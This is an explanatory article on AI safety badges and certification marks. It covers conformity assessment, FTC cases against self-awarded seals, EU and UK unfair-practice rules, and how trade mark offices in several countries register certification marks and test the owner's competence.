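# AI safety badges and certification marks: how to tell a government-recognised mark from a self-created seal

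## What a safety badge claims and who can stand behind it

An AI safety badge is a logo, seal or label that a company shows buyers as a sign that its AI product, or the company itself, is safe, secure or well run. Other products have long carried badges, such as the CE mark on toys sold in Europe and the Energy Star label on energy-efficient appliances in the United States. Governments, standards bodies, trade associations and private firms all create badges, and some sellers create them for their own products. A badge created without any testing can look the same on a web page as one that an outside laboratory granted after months of testing.

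Suppose a furniture retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages about deliveries and refunds. The purchasing manager finds a shield-shaped badge on one vendor's website, with a tick and the words "Certified Safe AI". Nobody on her staff could test the agent, so the badge matters to her. Most organisations, like this retailer, buy their AI rather than build it, as the British technology trade body techUK points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, and procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation.

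### What the buyer has to believe

To rely on the shield, the manager has to believe five things, and any of them can be false while the rest are true.

Before a customer-service agent can be certified as safe, somebody must write down what "safe" requires. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification published by two international standards organisations, calls this a "specified requirement" and defines it as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. "The agent shall behave responsibly" would qualify, though hardly any product could fail it. A precise standard is no better if it covers the wrong part. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard for the cord alone cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, because the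 heating element can still be dangerous. Similarly, a standard for the retailer's agent might cover the vendor's password policy but not the agent's habit of promising refunds that the shop does not offer.

Someone must also have checked the product against the standard. The ISO/IEC vocabulary separates this work (testing, inspection, audit) from attestation, which means issuing a statement that the product meets the requirements. A badge is only that statement, and it may not even concern the agent. Carnahan and Phelps describe certificates for management systems, which cover how a company organises its work, alongside certificates for products. The badge may also be out of date. Slides from NIST list "What about assurances next week?" among the questions behind any attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading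 within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

The manager also assumes that the tester was both independent of the vendor and competent, but a tester can be one without the other. A consultant with no ties to the vendor may not know how to trick a language model into misbehaving, while the vendor's own engineers may know exactly how but have good reason to stop early. Competence is harder to judge from outside. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance (testing and vouching for AI systems) and described the quality of their services as unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

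Finally, she may assume that someone has checked the certifier. This is usually done through accreditation, a formal check that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. She cannot tell from a shield whether anyone carried out that check.

Even if all five beliefs are true, the retailer does not have a warranty. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

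### The parties

A badge can involve up to six parties. The seller (here the vendor of the agent) wants the badge. The scheme owner owns it and writes the rules. The certifier decides whether a product or organisation meets those rules, and an accreditation body may check the certifier. The state can require the badge by law, own the scheme, choose the assessors, or have no role. The buyer sees the resulting badge.

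One organisation can hold several of these roles. According to ISO/IEC, a scheme owner can be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself, and it does not have to run its own scheme. So the shield might belong to an industry association, with a testing firm deciding who gets it and a national body vetting the testing firm. Or the vendor might have filled every role itself. In that case the shield is a self-awarded seal, which is a badge that a seller, or a firm tied to it, created and gave to the seller's own product.

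The type of assessment depends on the assessor's relationship to the product. The seller carries out a first-party assessment itself or through an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a retailer testing an AI agent before signing a contract, or a consumer organisation. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the seller and has no user interest in the product. In the profession's terminology, a seller's statement about its own product is a declaration, and only a third party's statement is a certification. A seller that did its own testing is therefore misusing the term if it labels its product "Certified Safe AI".

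Writers on AI audits do not all use these terms in the same way. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts contractors hired by the developer, including the big accounting firms, as second-party, and only organisations with no contract with the developer as third-party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant's audit third-party but not "external" oversight, because of who pays for it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an assessor that charges a fee, as ordinary certifiers do, is still a third party unless the seller controls it. According to the NIST slides, the assessor has no interest in the sale between seller and buyer but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

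The case for outside assessors rests on incentives. A developer has to judge whether its product is safe enough while also trying to get it to market, and Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They add that without credible checks, a careless company can make much the same safety claims as a careful one, and more cheaply. Some of them work for firms that sell assurance, which is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm for audits, but the argument about incentives holds whoever makes it. They also concede that outsiders often lack the access they need. A company's own assessors can look inside the system, while an outsider with only the public product may miss problems that aren't visible from using it.

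A seller's declaration also has some value. Carnahan and Phelps say it generally suits cases where a product that falls short would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to take bad products off the market. That may include an agent that answers questions about sofa dimensions, but less obviously one that can issue refunds and read customers' addresses.

### What official recognition recognises

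A vendor that wants a more credible safety badge can seek several kinds of recognition from an official body, each covering something different.

| Kind of recognition | Who gives it | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nothing; the badge rests on its issuer's word |
| Ordinary trade mark registration | Trade mark office | The name or logo, as a sign of whose goods these are |
| Certification mark registration | Trade mark office | The badge as a sign that goods meet a standard; in some countries, also its owner's competence to certify |
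| Accreditation | Usually a national accreditation body | The certifier's competence and impartiality for a stated kind of work |
| Mark created by statute | Legislature | The product's conformity with legal requirements, on the word of the seller or of an outside assessor |
| Designation of an assessor | State agency | The assessor's expertise for the task that a law describes |

Most of these decisions do not involve assessing the product. Under the UK's *Trade Marks Act 1994*, a trade mark is a sign that can distinguish one business's goods or services from another's, so registering the shield as an ordinary trade mark does not involve judging whether the agent works. *Certification mark applications*, guidance from the US trade mark office (USPTO), describes a certification mark as a type of trade mark that shows consumers that goods or services, or their providers, have met certain standards.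 Countries differ on whether the office also examines the owner's competence. UK law makes competence a condition of registration, while the EU's trade mark directive, in the chapter *Substantive law on trade marks*, allows member states to do the same but does not require it.

Accreditation and designation apply to the assessor. Carnahan and Phelps describe how OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, recognises private laboratories under its product-safety rules and continues to audit them. That gives a buyer some reason to trust a laboratory's work, but it does not mean that OSHA has examined each product the laboratory passes. Only a mark created by statute applies to the product itself, and even then it may appear on a product that no official has examined.

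People use "government-recognised" for many kinds of badge. The Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation*, guidance for British businesses and government departments, calls UKAS the sole "government recognised" national accreditation body. UKAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes it as formally recognised by the government, although it is a private company that distributes no profits. In both documents, the phrase means that the state has appointed UKAS as the one body that accredits others. UKAS accredits certifiers, and those certifiers approve products, so the state's decision is two steps removed from any product. A vendor might use the phrase because UKAS accredited its certifier, because that certifier approved its product, or because a trade mark office accepted its logo. A manager could not tell which from the words alone, and would need to know which office decided,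 what it decided, and whether the decision was about the logo, the certifier or the AI agent itself.

Sellers have a reason to imply government recognition, because looking official is an easy way to make a badge seem legitimate and credible. The UK roadmap states that, for the public, the organisation that assures an AI product is as important as the process it follows. In the United States, NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a federal report on AI accountability, left open whether government or private bodies should lead AI certification, and repeated a commenter's warning that certification programmes struggle to gain enough legitimacy and credibility.

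### Who created the badge, and could the product have failed?

Whether a government recognises a badge and whether the badge rests on a real assessment are separate questions. A badge is a rubber stamp if its issuer, whether a start-up or a ministry, did not carry out an assessment that could realistically have ended in refusal. That possibility is part of what assessment means, and ISO/IEC notes that the process can demonstrate that a product does not meet the requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) similarly requires an effective external audit of AI to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people who depend on the audit can act.

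The CE mark shows that a mark can have an official origin without any official having approved the product. According to *CE marking*, a European Union guidance page for businesses, no central EU body gives permission to use the mark. The manufacturer affixes it to declare that the product met EU requirements when it went on the market. For some products, typically the riskier ones, the law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a member state. For others, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself. The visible difference is a four-digit number beside the mark, which appears when a notified body was involved. National authorities may inspect products later, which gives manufacturers a reason to be truthful, but a product can be sold before any such inspection takes place.

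Private badges range from rigorous to meaningless. An association with no state backing can publish a demanding test, hire people who know how to run it, and turn applicants away. But according to the EU page, organisations may also issue "voluntary certificates" without testing the product, and these can mislead customers and regulators.

A badge is more likely to be rigorous if the criteria were fixed before testing began, the testers had proper access to the system, and the certifier has withdrawn a badge before. The number of refusals is less informative, because applicants may repair faults during an assessment and pass at the second attempt, so even a strict scheme may reject few of them outright. It is also a good sign, though a weak one, if the certifier keeps its fee whatever it decides, since a certifier that fails too many applicants may still lose future customers. Brundage and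 colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

The furniture retailer's manager can send the vendor one email asking for the document that sets out the requirements, the name of whoever decided that the agent met them, and the version of the agent they examined. She can also ask what happens to a product that falls short. If the vendor cannot explain how its agent could have been refused the shield, she should not count the shield as evidence that the agent is safe.

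## Seals that sellers award themselves and when they are unlawful

Moonlight Slumber, an Illinois maker of baby mattresses, advertised its products as certified by the "Green Safety Shield". According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, the shield was the company's own designation, and it did not tell customers this. Parents cannot measure the fumes from a mattress, just as the furniture retailer cannot test an AI agent, so they had reason to rely on what looked like an independent opinion.

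US law allows a company to design a seal and put it on its own product, but not to mislead buyers about what the seal means. The FTC's cases against what its staff call "selfie seals" are a useful guide to how a regulator might treat a self-awarded AI badge. The companies settled, usually without admitting anything, so most of the facts below are the FTC's allegations.

### What makes a seal deceptive

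Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to their decision. The false claim can be implied, which is important for seals because they often consist of a picture and two or three words. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

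A seal can imply that somebody outside the company awarded it. The FTC believes consumers likely read such seals as a claim of independent certification. A seal can also imply that somebody evaluated the product against a standard, and either implication can be false while the other is true.

The FTC also objects when a company hides its connection to the certifier. The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of Moonlight Slumber, LLC* (2017) requires disclosure of any "unexpected material connection", meaning a relationship that might affect a certification's credibility and that consumers would not reasonably expect. Under the order, any certification that Moonlight Slumber awards to its own product creates such a connection.

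A firm can also break the law by giving other businesses the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This makes a badge issuer liable even if it never deals with a consumer, and a manufacturer liable for misleading leaflets it sends to shops.

### The paint seal in the Green Guides

The FTC applies these ideas to seals in its Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental marketing. The first example in the relevant section, 16 CFR 260.6 (eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*), is a paint advertisement with a "GreenLogo" seal and the words "GreenLogo for Environmental Excellence". The advertisement likely conveys that an independent certifier with expertise in paint awarded the seal, and that the paint has far-reaching environmental benefits.

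If the manufacturer awarded the seal to its own paint, and no independent certifier objectively evaluated the paint, the claim is deceptive. The manufacturer can correct this with clear and prominent wording beside the seal, which must convey that the manufacturer awarded the seal itself and that the seal refers only to specific and limited benefits. Without the second disclosure, a buyer could still believe that the paint is good for the environment in every respect.

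The Green Guides also give examples of less obvious ties between sellers and certifiers. A seal from "The Forest Products Industry Association" is likely acceptable because buyers can tell from the name that the certifier belongs to the industry. A "Certified Non-Toxic" seal is deceptive if industry members can veto changes to the certifier's standards, even if outsiders hold most seats on its board. A lighting manufacturer misleads buyers if it displays the logo of the "EcoFriendly Building Association" merely because it is a member. It could avoid this by stating that the association has not evaluated the product. An AI vendor that displays the logo of a "responsible AI" alliance it has joined is in much the same position.

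A seller does not need to disclose a reasonable certification fee, because buyers expect companies to pay for certification. Even with a genuine outside certificate, the seller is still responsible for its claims and needs evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys.

The Green Guides cover environmental claims and do not have the force of law, so in a case about an AI badge the FTC would have to show deception under Section 5. The reasoning is not specific to paint, though, and the FTC has already used it against a data protection badge.

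SkyMed, a company that sells emergency travel and medical evacuation plans, displayed a "HIPAA Compliance" seal on every page of its website from 2014 to April 2019. HIPAA is a US law that protects health data. In its complaint, *In the Matter of SkyMed International, Inc* (2020), the FTC alleges that the seal implied a review by a government agency or other third party, when none had taken place. The seal appeared near two others provided by third parties, which may have made it more convincing. In March 2019 a security researcher found an unsecured SkyMed database online with about 130,000 membership records. SkyMed has since admitted that the seal should not have been on the site. According to the FTC, the settlement requires SkyMed to have a third party assess its security programme every two years.

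This is the closest precedent for the retailer's shield. Customers could not inspect the technical quality at issue, and the FTC found that the seal implied an outside review even though it mentioned only a law.

### Seals on a company's own products

Benjamin Moore put a "Green Promise" seal on some of its paints, and ICP Construction put an "Eco Assurance" seal on its Muralo paint labels. Each company had awarded the seal to itself, but the FTC thought consumers likely understood both seals as endorsements from an independent third party. The FTC also charged the companies with giving retailers misleading marketing materials. The FTC (2018) approved final orders that require both companies to disclose that they awarded the seals themselves.

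The FTC alleged that the two owners of NextGen Nutritionals, a Florida seller of dietary supplements, also created and owned Ethical Site, the certifier behind the seal on their websites. Visitors who clicked the "Certified Ethical Site" seal reached another site, which described the seller's website as verified, "ethical" and "trustworthy". A "click to verify" link is therefore weak evidence of independence, since a seller can also build the page it leads to.

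The settlement in that case bars the defendants from falsely claiming that a seal came from an independent entity. It also imposed a judgment of $1,344,173, which the FTC agreed to partly suspend once they paid $29,030, because they could not afford more. The judgment covered the whole case, including claims that one supplement stopped the spread of HIV, so it does not show what a misleading seal alone would cost.

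*FTC Seal of Disapproval for "Selfie" Certification Marks* (Edelman, 2017) describes a trampoline company that promoted its products with a "Trampoline Safety of America" logo. The supposedly independent organisation was a front for the two brothers who owned the company.

### Seals sold to other companies

A company that sells badges can be independent of its customers and still certify them without checking their claims. From 2009 to 2010 Tested Green, a Washington firm, sold environmental certifications for $189.95 or $549.95 a year. It told applicants that they would answer questions about their green activities, and that the more expensive certification might involve a site visit. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC* (2011), applicants only had to give a name, an address and a credit card payment. All 129 paying applicants received the certification.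 Tested Green also advertised endorsements from two associations that its owner ran.

Made in USA Brand, an Ohio company, charged between $250 and $2,000 for a one-year licence to use its seal. Any company could get a licence by declaring that it met the FTC's standard for "Made in USA" claims, which requires a product to be "all or virtually all" made in the country. The FTC alleged that Made in USA Brand had no procedure for checking these declarations and had never rejected an application or withdrawn a licence.

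Under the 2014 settlement, Made in USA Brand may not claim that a product meets its standard unless it evaluates the product independently and objectively or discloses that companies certify themselves. The second option lets it keep selling the same licence on the same terms without testing products, provided that buyers can see what the seal means.

Bollman Hat Company combined both kinds of deception. It put an "American Made Matters" seal on its own hats and, through a wholly owned subsidiary, licensed the seal to other firms for $99 a year. To qualify, a firm had to claim that it had a US factory or a product with a US-origin label. It also had to declare that at least one product underwent final assembly or transformation in the United States and that at least half of that product's cost arose there. According to the FTC, nobody checked these declarations. More than 70% of Bollman's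 own hat styles were imported as finished products.

Under the FTC's 2018 order in *In the Matter of Bollman Hat Company*, Bollman must disclose its connection to the seal when it uses the seal on its own hats. For other firms' products, it must either arrange an independent evaluation or disclose that they may qualify through self-certification. If Bollman relies on that disclosure for a claim about a product's origin, it must also have no reason to know that the firm's declaration is misleading. So a badge seller that prints "self-certified" on its logo still cannot ignore evidence that a licensee is lying.

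Some issuers check less than their seals imply. ControlScan sold privacy and security seals to websites. According to the FTC, the seals showed the current date, although the company reviewed some sites only weekly and did no ongoing review of others. For other seals it had done "little or no verification". ControlScan had to tell its customers to take the seals down, and its founder gave up $102,000. An AI badge showing today's date could mislead in the same way if the certifier last examined the model in March. HBW Insight's *FTC Diagnosis For 'Doctor Trusted' Certificates* reports that a firm sold supplement marketers a seal implying evaluation by doctors using their medical expertise, when the reviews were superficial.

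In 2015 FTC staff also sent warning letters to five providers of environmental seals and to businesses that displayed them (32 businesses according to an FTC blog post, 28 according to its press release). The letters objected to vague seals that did not explain why a product had earned them. They were not findings that anyone had broken the law, and the FTC did not name the recipients. Staff wrote to both groups because a certifier and the company displaying its seal are each responsible for avoiding misleading claims, so an AI vendor could not simply blame the firm that sold it a seal.

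### What disclosure can cure

In most of these cases, a short statement beside the seal could have corrected the false impression about who awarded it or what checks were done.

| Seal | What buyers could wrongly believe | What the seller needed to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Green Safety Shield | An outside body certified the mattresses | Moonlight Slumber awarded the seal to its own mattresses, for specific and limited benefits |
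| Green Promise | An outside body certified the paint | Benjamin Moore awarded the seal to its own paint, for specific and limited benefits |
| American Made Matters, on Bollman's hats | An independent organisation endorsed the hats | Bollman owns the organisation behind the seal |
| American Made Matters, on other firms' goods | Somebody checked that the goods were American-made | The firms certified themselves, under a rule that asks for only half the cost of one product |
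| Certified Ethical Site | An independent body verified the website | The website's owners also own the certifier |
| Made in USA Brand | Somebody checked where the products came from | The companies certified themselves |

Disclosure would not have made the sellers' product claims true or well supported. Bollman would still have been selling imported hats, and NextGen would still have lacked evidence for its health claims. The paint and mattress companies also needed evidence for their claims about fumes.

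The statement also has to be where buyers will see it. The proposed order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Benjamin Moore & Co., Inc* (2017) requires disclosures to be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A disclosure behind a hyperlink or in a pop-up is not close enough to the seal. The FTC wanted Made in USA Brand to put its disclosure on the logo as well as in its promotional materials. This matters for AI badges, which vendors tend to display as small images on web pages. A logo may look like any other graphic, so many visitors will not click on it.

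As a narrow exception, the Green Guides let a certifier that has evaluated 35 environmental attributes of a window cleaner link to the full list, if the text by the seal already tells buyers that the certifier looked only at certain attributes. On the same principle, a vendor could reasonably put a long AI test report behind a link, but not the fact that it wrote the report itself.

Bollman's seal shows both the value and the limits of this remedy. Mondaq's *FTC Settles Claims Over Deceptive Made in USA Ads by Haberdasher* reports that members who met only the looser standard were afterwards directed to a new version of the seal, which carried the words "self-certified" and stated that at least 50% of the cost arose in the United States. A careful shopper could now learn what the seal meant, but the organisation kept the old, unqualified seal to promote itself.

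The financial risk to a seller can be small. Edelman (2018) points out in *An FTC Twofer* that Bollman paid no fine, and the orders against Moonlight Slumber and Benjamin Moore mainly govern future conduct. A company has a stronger reason to avoid repeating the conduct than to avoid it the first time, because breaching such an order carries civil penalties, which could reach $40,654 per violation at the time of the Moonlight Slumber settlement.

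A newer FTC rule on reviews may change this for some seals. It prohibits a business from misrepresenting that an entity it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own, as the FTC (2025) restated in a template for warning letters. The FTC can seek penalties for a knowing first violation. The rule would clearly cover a vendor that secretly ran a website ranking AI agents. Whether it covers a bare seal on the vendor's own agent is less clear, because the seal might not count as a review of a category.

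### Three versions of the AI shield

Suppose first that the vendor designed the "Certified Safe AI" shield itself and does not tell the furniture retailer. The word "certified" and the tick suggest that an outside expert examined the agent. If none did, the shield is very likely deceptive under Section 5, even if the vendor's own engineers tested the agent for months. Their tests might support a claim that the agent is safe, but not the implied claim that someone independent found it safe. If the vendor also gives the shield to resellers, it risks liability for supplying the means to deceive.

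Suppose the vendor keeps the shield but adds a line beneath it: "We award this badge to our own products. In June we tested version 4 for unauthorised refunds and leaks of customer addresses." This discloses the vendor's connection to the badge and narrows the claim to two risks. The vendor still needs good evidence from those tests, and it has to change the line when version 5 replaces version 4. "Certified Safe AI" is still a poor heading, because the FTC's orders do not allow other wording to contradict a disclosure, and "safe" is a very broad claim, rather like "green". "Tested by us for refund and privacy errors" would be much easier to defend, though less impressive.

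In the third version, an unrelated company sells the shield to any AI vendor that pays $500 and ticks a box to confirm that its product is safe. The shield does come from an outsider, since the badge company has no stake in the retailer's vendor, but it implies an evaluation that never took place, as with Made in USA Brand. The badge company could be liable for the implied claim and for giving its customers the means to repeat it, and the vendor could be liable for displaying the shield. They could correct the false implication by putting "self-certified" on the shield, or the badge company could start evaluating products. Either way, the vendor would still need evidence that its agent is safe.

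These applications are by analogy, since none of the seal cases above concerned an AI product, and it is unclear whether any regulator has acted against an AI safety badge. The FTC has acted against other claims about AI. In January 2025 it announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its ties to them. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Neither case involved a self-awarded seal, but an AI badge could easily combine the two problems in the accessiBe case, an unsupported claim of compliance and a false appearance of independence.

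### Stricter rules in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator need not show that they affected anyone's decision. They include displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation, and claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not.

These entries work best against a seller that misuses someone else's badge. A vendor that owns its shield can authorise itself to display it, so a regulator may have to rely instead on the directive's general ban on misleading practices, which covers statements and symbols about a product's approval. The regulator would then have to show that the shield was likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

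Directive (EU) 2024/825 closes this gap for sustainability labels. It adds to the blacklist any such label that is neither based on a certification scheme nor established by public authorities, and it requires member states to apply the ban from 27 September 2026. The ban applies even if the seller discloses that the label is its own. If Benjamin Moore sold paint to European consumers with a Green Promise seal and a prominent note that the seal was its own, the note would satisfy the FTC on the question of independence, but the seal would still fall under the EU ban.

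Under the directive's definition, a certification scheme must publish its terms and be open to every trader willing and able to comply. Its owner must consult experts and stakeholders on the requirements and have procedures to suspend or withdraw the label. Compliance must be monitored by a third party whose competence and independence from both the scheme owner and the trader are based on international, EU or national standards and procedures. The monitoring requirement alone would have disqualified Tested Green and Made in USA Brand.

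Whether the ban covers an AI badge depends on what the badge promotes. The directive defines a sustainability label as a voluntary mark that sets a product, process or business apart by its environmental or social characteristics. A "Low-Carbon AI" badge clearly qualifies. "Fair AI" or "Ethical AI" may also qualify, because the directive's introductory text lists respect for human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments as examples of social characteristics. "Certified Safe AI" is less clear. If it means that an agent resists hackers and does not make up refunds, it describes how well the product works and probably falls outside the ban. If the vendor explains "safe" as "free of discrimination", the ban is much more likely to apply.

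In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the older rules on unfair trading in April 2025. Its blacklist also prohibits displaying a trust mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a body has approved a product. As passed, the Act has no equivalent of the EU's ban on uncertified sustainability labels, so a self-awarded seal again falls mainly under the general rules on misleading practices. Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a first breach, a much larger risk than Bollman faced.

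Both blacklists protect consumers, so they would not cover the furniture retailer, which is a business. If it were in Europe, its manager would have to rely on separate EU and UK rules on misleading advertising to traders, which have no list of forbidden badges. Someone would have to show that the shield was deceptive and likely to affect a trader's decisions. US law distinguishes less between consumers and businesses, since Section 5 covers commerce generally and one of the examples in the Green Guides is an industry sales brochure.

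## How a certification mark is registered and what the competence test checks

A vendor that designs a "Certified Safe AI" shield for its own agent cannot lawfully register it in the UK as a certification mark, because the owner of such a mark may not supply the kind of product it certifies. An outside firm that tests customer-service agents could register the shield and license it to every vendor whose agent passes. The firm could then sue vendors that display the shield without permission, and truthfully tell buyers that a government office had found the firm competent to certify AI agents.

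UK examiners usually decide that an applicant is competent to certify by reading the scheme's rules and an explanation of the applicant's background, so the finding is a weaker endorsement than it may sound. The trade mark offices of the United States and the EU register certification marks without making this finding.

### From application to registration in the UK

The conditions for registering a certification mark are in Schedule 2 of the *Trade Marks Act 1994*. The Trade Marks Registry's *Certification and collective marks*, a manual for examiners and applicants, explains how the UK Intellectual Property Office (IPO) applies them.

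Examiners first check whether the sign can distinguish certified products from uncertified ones. In the manual's example of cotton shirts, "Guaranteed 100% cotton" would fail because every shirt maker should be free to use the phrase and because buyers would take the guarantee to be the maker's own. "Cottonmark 100% cotton" would pass because the invented word suggests a certification scheme. By this reasoning, the words "Certified Safe AI" alone could draw an objection, but the firm could add an invented name or a distinctive design. Examiners also object to a sign that the public would mistake for an ordinary trade mark, though the applicant can usually answer that objection by adding the words "certification mark".

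The ban on certifying one's own goods is in paragraph 4 of the schedule. The registry does not investigate what an applicant sells. It objects if the applicant already owns an ordinary trade mark for identical goods or services, but drops the objection once the applicant states that it does not trade in them. According to the manual, every applicant also confirms in writing that other businesses will supply the certified goods, but this practice seems to have loosened. Mark Studley, who leads the IPO's small team for these marks, gave a webinar to trade mark attorneys. According to CITMA's report on it, *Pick up the phone*, the IPO used to make all applicants confirm that they did not operate in the field, and now only makes them aware of the rule. If an owner does trade in the certified goods, somebody else has to notice and challenge the registration.

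This ban rules out the simplest self-awarded seals, so Moonlight Slumber could not have registered its Green Safety Shield for mattresses under UK law. A seal owned by a sister company is harder to detect, because the schedule refers to the mark's proprietor (its legal owner), and a company that exists only to own a seal may sell nothing. NextGen's and Bollman's seals both involved a separate company. An examiner who relies on the applicant's word and a search of the register could easily miss the link between the two companies.

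The applicant must also file regulations of use, normally within three months, although the office grants extensions. Paragraph 6 of the schedule, *Certification marks*, lists what the regulations must cover. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of what the testing firm might write for its shield.

| Required content | What examiners look for | Possible rule for the shield |
|---|---|---|
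| Who may use the mark | Normally, anyone whose product qualifies | Any company that sells a customer-service agent |
| The characteristics certified | A clear, objective and ideally measurable statement | The agent grants no refund outside the shop's written policy during the test |
| Testing and supervision | Who tests, how they do it, and how the owner supervises use of the mark afterwards | 2,000 test conversations, repeated whenever the vendor changes the model |
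| Fees | Charges in proportion to the work, and not high enough to shut businesses out | £8,000 for each agent |
| Disputes | An appeal to somebody independent of the owner | A specialist arbitrator |

Under the manual, the registrar must be satisfied that adequate testing takes place, so that the public can have confidence in the certification. Studley told attorneys that a phrase like "follows good business practices" is not specific enough. To register its mark, Tested Green, which checked nothing, would have had to create a testing procedure or lie about having one.

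But the examiners are not experts in the products, as the CITMA report acknowledges, and they deal with everything from carpentry to farming. They can probably tell that "no refund outside the written policy" is measurable. They would find it much harder to know whether 2,000 conversations are enough, or whether the conversations include the tricks a dishonest customer would try. If they find the regulations unacceptable, the applicant can revise the regulations until they pass.

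After accepting the application, the office publishes it and opens the regulations to public inspection. Anyone may oppose the registration, including on the ground that the applicant is not competent. Because the regulations are public, the furniture retailer's manager could read exactly what the shield certifies without asking the vendor, which she could not do with a private seal whose owner does not publish its rules.

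### What counts as competence

Paragraph 7 allows registration only if "the applicant is competent to certify the goods or services" that the mark covers. It does not define competence, so the registry's practice matters a good deal.

The registry is unlikely to ask any questions if the applicant is an established trade body or a government department. It asks all other applicants to explain why they are competent. The explanation has no set form, and the manual says an account of the applicant's history in the field "will often suffice". The CITMA report describes competence as having enough resources to run the scheme, and gives the example of a single person, who typically could not assess companies across a whole industry.

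So the testing firm might satisfy the registry with a few pages about its founders, its past clients and the size of its staff. Neither document mentions visiting an applicant's premises, questioning its testers or giving them a faulty product to see whether they find the fault. Accreditation involves a much closer examination, but UK trade mark law does not require it.

Asking about an applicant's history makes sense in an established trade. A body that has graded wool for forty years has probably learned to recognise bad wool, since its customers would have complained otherwise. An applicant that wants to certify AI agents may have only two or three years of history, and may have spent them writing policies for clients rather than testing models by attacking them.

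The UK registry asks less of applicants with an established place in the industry, and this easy treatment of trade bodies is also questionable for a safety badge. An association of AI vendors may well have the money and staff to run a scheme, but its members are the companies that want the badge. The ban on trading would not obviously exclude the association, since it sells no agents itself. Under the FTC's Green Guides, by contrast, industry influence over a certifier's standards can make a seal deceptive.

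### Competence tests in other countries

| Register | Must the owner be competent to certify? | Who decides, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Examiners, mostly on the applicant's history and resources |
| Ireland (1996 Act) | Yes | A government minister, who may consult experts |
| Singapore | Yes | Examiners, on much the same basis as in the UK |
| New Zealand | Yes | Examiners, on the applicant's resources and its reputation in the trade |
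| Taiwan | Yes | The trade mark office |
| Australia | The rules must demand competent certifiers | The competition regulator |
| United States | No | The owner declares that it controls the mark |
| EU-wide mark | No | The owner files regulations and declares that it does not trade in the certified goods |

Singapore's statute repeats the British conditions almost word for word. Under *Certification Marks* (2022), the manual of Singapore's intellectual property office (IPOS), examiners likewise accept trade bodies and government departments and ask other applicants about their history. The manual is stricter about some details. Examiners must search for ordinary trade marks that the applicant owns for identical goods, and an applicant can answer an objection with evidence such as its incorporation papers or with a written denial. The regulations must explain the method of testing and include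 any timetable for inspections. The manual's model rules for a tea certification set separate tests for quality, water content and residues, to be done at least once a year and after any significant change in how the tea is produced. An AI scheme that followed these rules would have to state which changes to a model trigger a new test.

IPONZ's *Certification marks*, a guideline that New Zealand's intellectual property office has since replaced, divided competence to certify into two parts. "Internal" competency meant access to the skills and resources to certify with authority, and the applicant had to name whoever would supervise the scheme and state how often they would inspect. "External" competency meant the confidence of the trade, which an applicant could show with letters from reputable people in it. Such letters at least come from someone other than the applicant, but where sellers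 pay for the badge, they may have confidence in a certifier because it is lenient. The guideline also required objective criteria and rejected "good design" and "good practice" as too subjective, but it told examiners not to get too involved in the technical requirements, because others could later apply to have the regulations altered or the registration cancelled.

The Irish Statute Book's *Trade Marks Act, 1996* (1996), as passed, gives the decision to a higher-level official, a minister, who must be satisfied that the applicant is competent. The minister may refer the question to a person or body with relevant experience and consider their advice. This is the most promising arrangement for a technical subject because the minister does not have to judge AI testing alone. But consultation is optional, so a minister who is satisfied with the applicant's paperwork can decide without expert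 advice.

The competence condition can be very brief. According to the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office's *What is a “certification mark”?* (2008), the applicant must be a legal person, group or government agency "capable of certifying" other people's goods or services.

In Australia, under the Trade Marks Act 1995, the trade mark office sends the scheme's rules to a second regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. The commission must be satisfied that the attributes the rules require of certifiers are enough for them to assess products competently, and that the rules would not harm the public. If the testing firm's rules allowed anyone with a business degree to test AI agents, the commission could object. But it judges the qualifications on paper and does not have to watch a certifier at work. The advantage of involving a competition authority is that it knows what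 an unfair or exclusionary scheme looks like, which a trade mark examiner may not.

### The United States: control instead of competence

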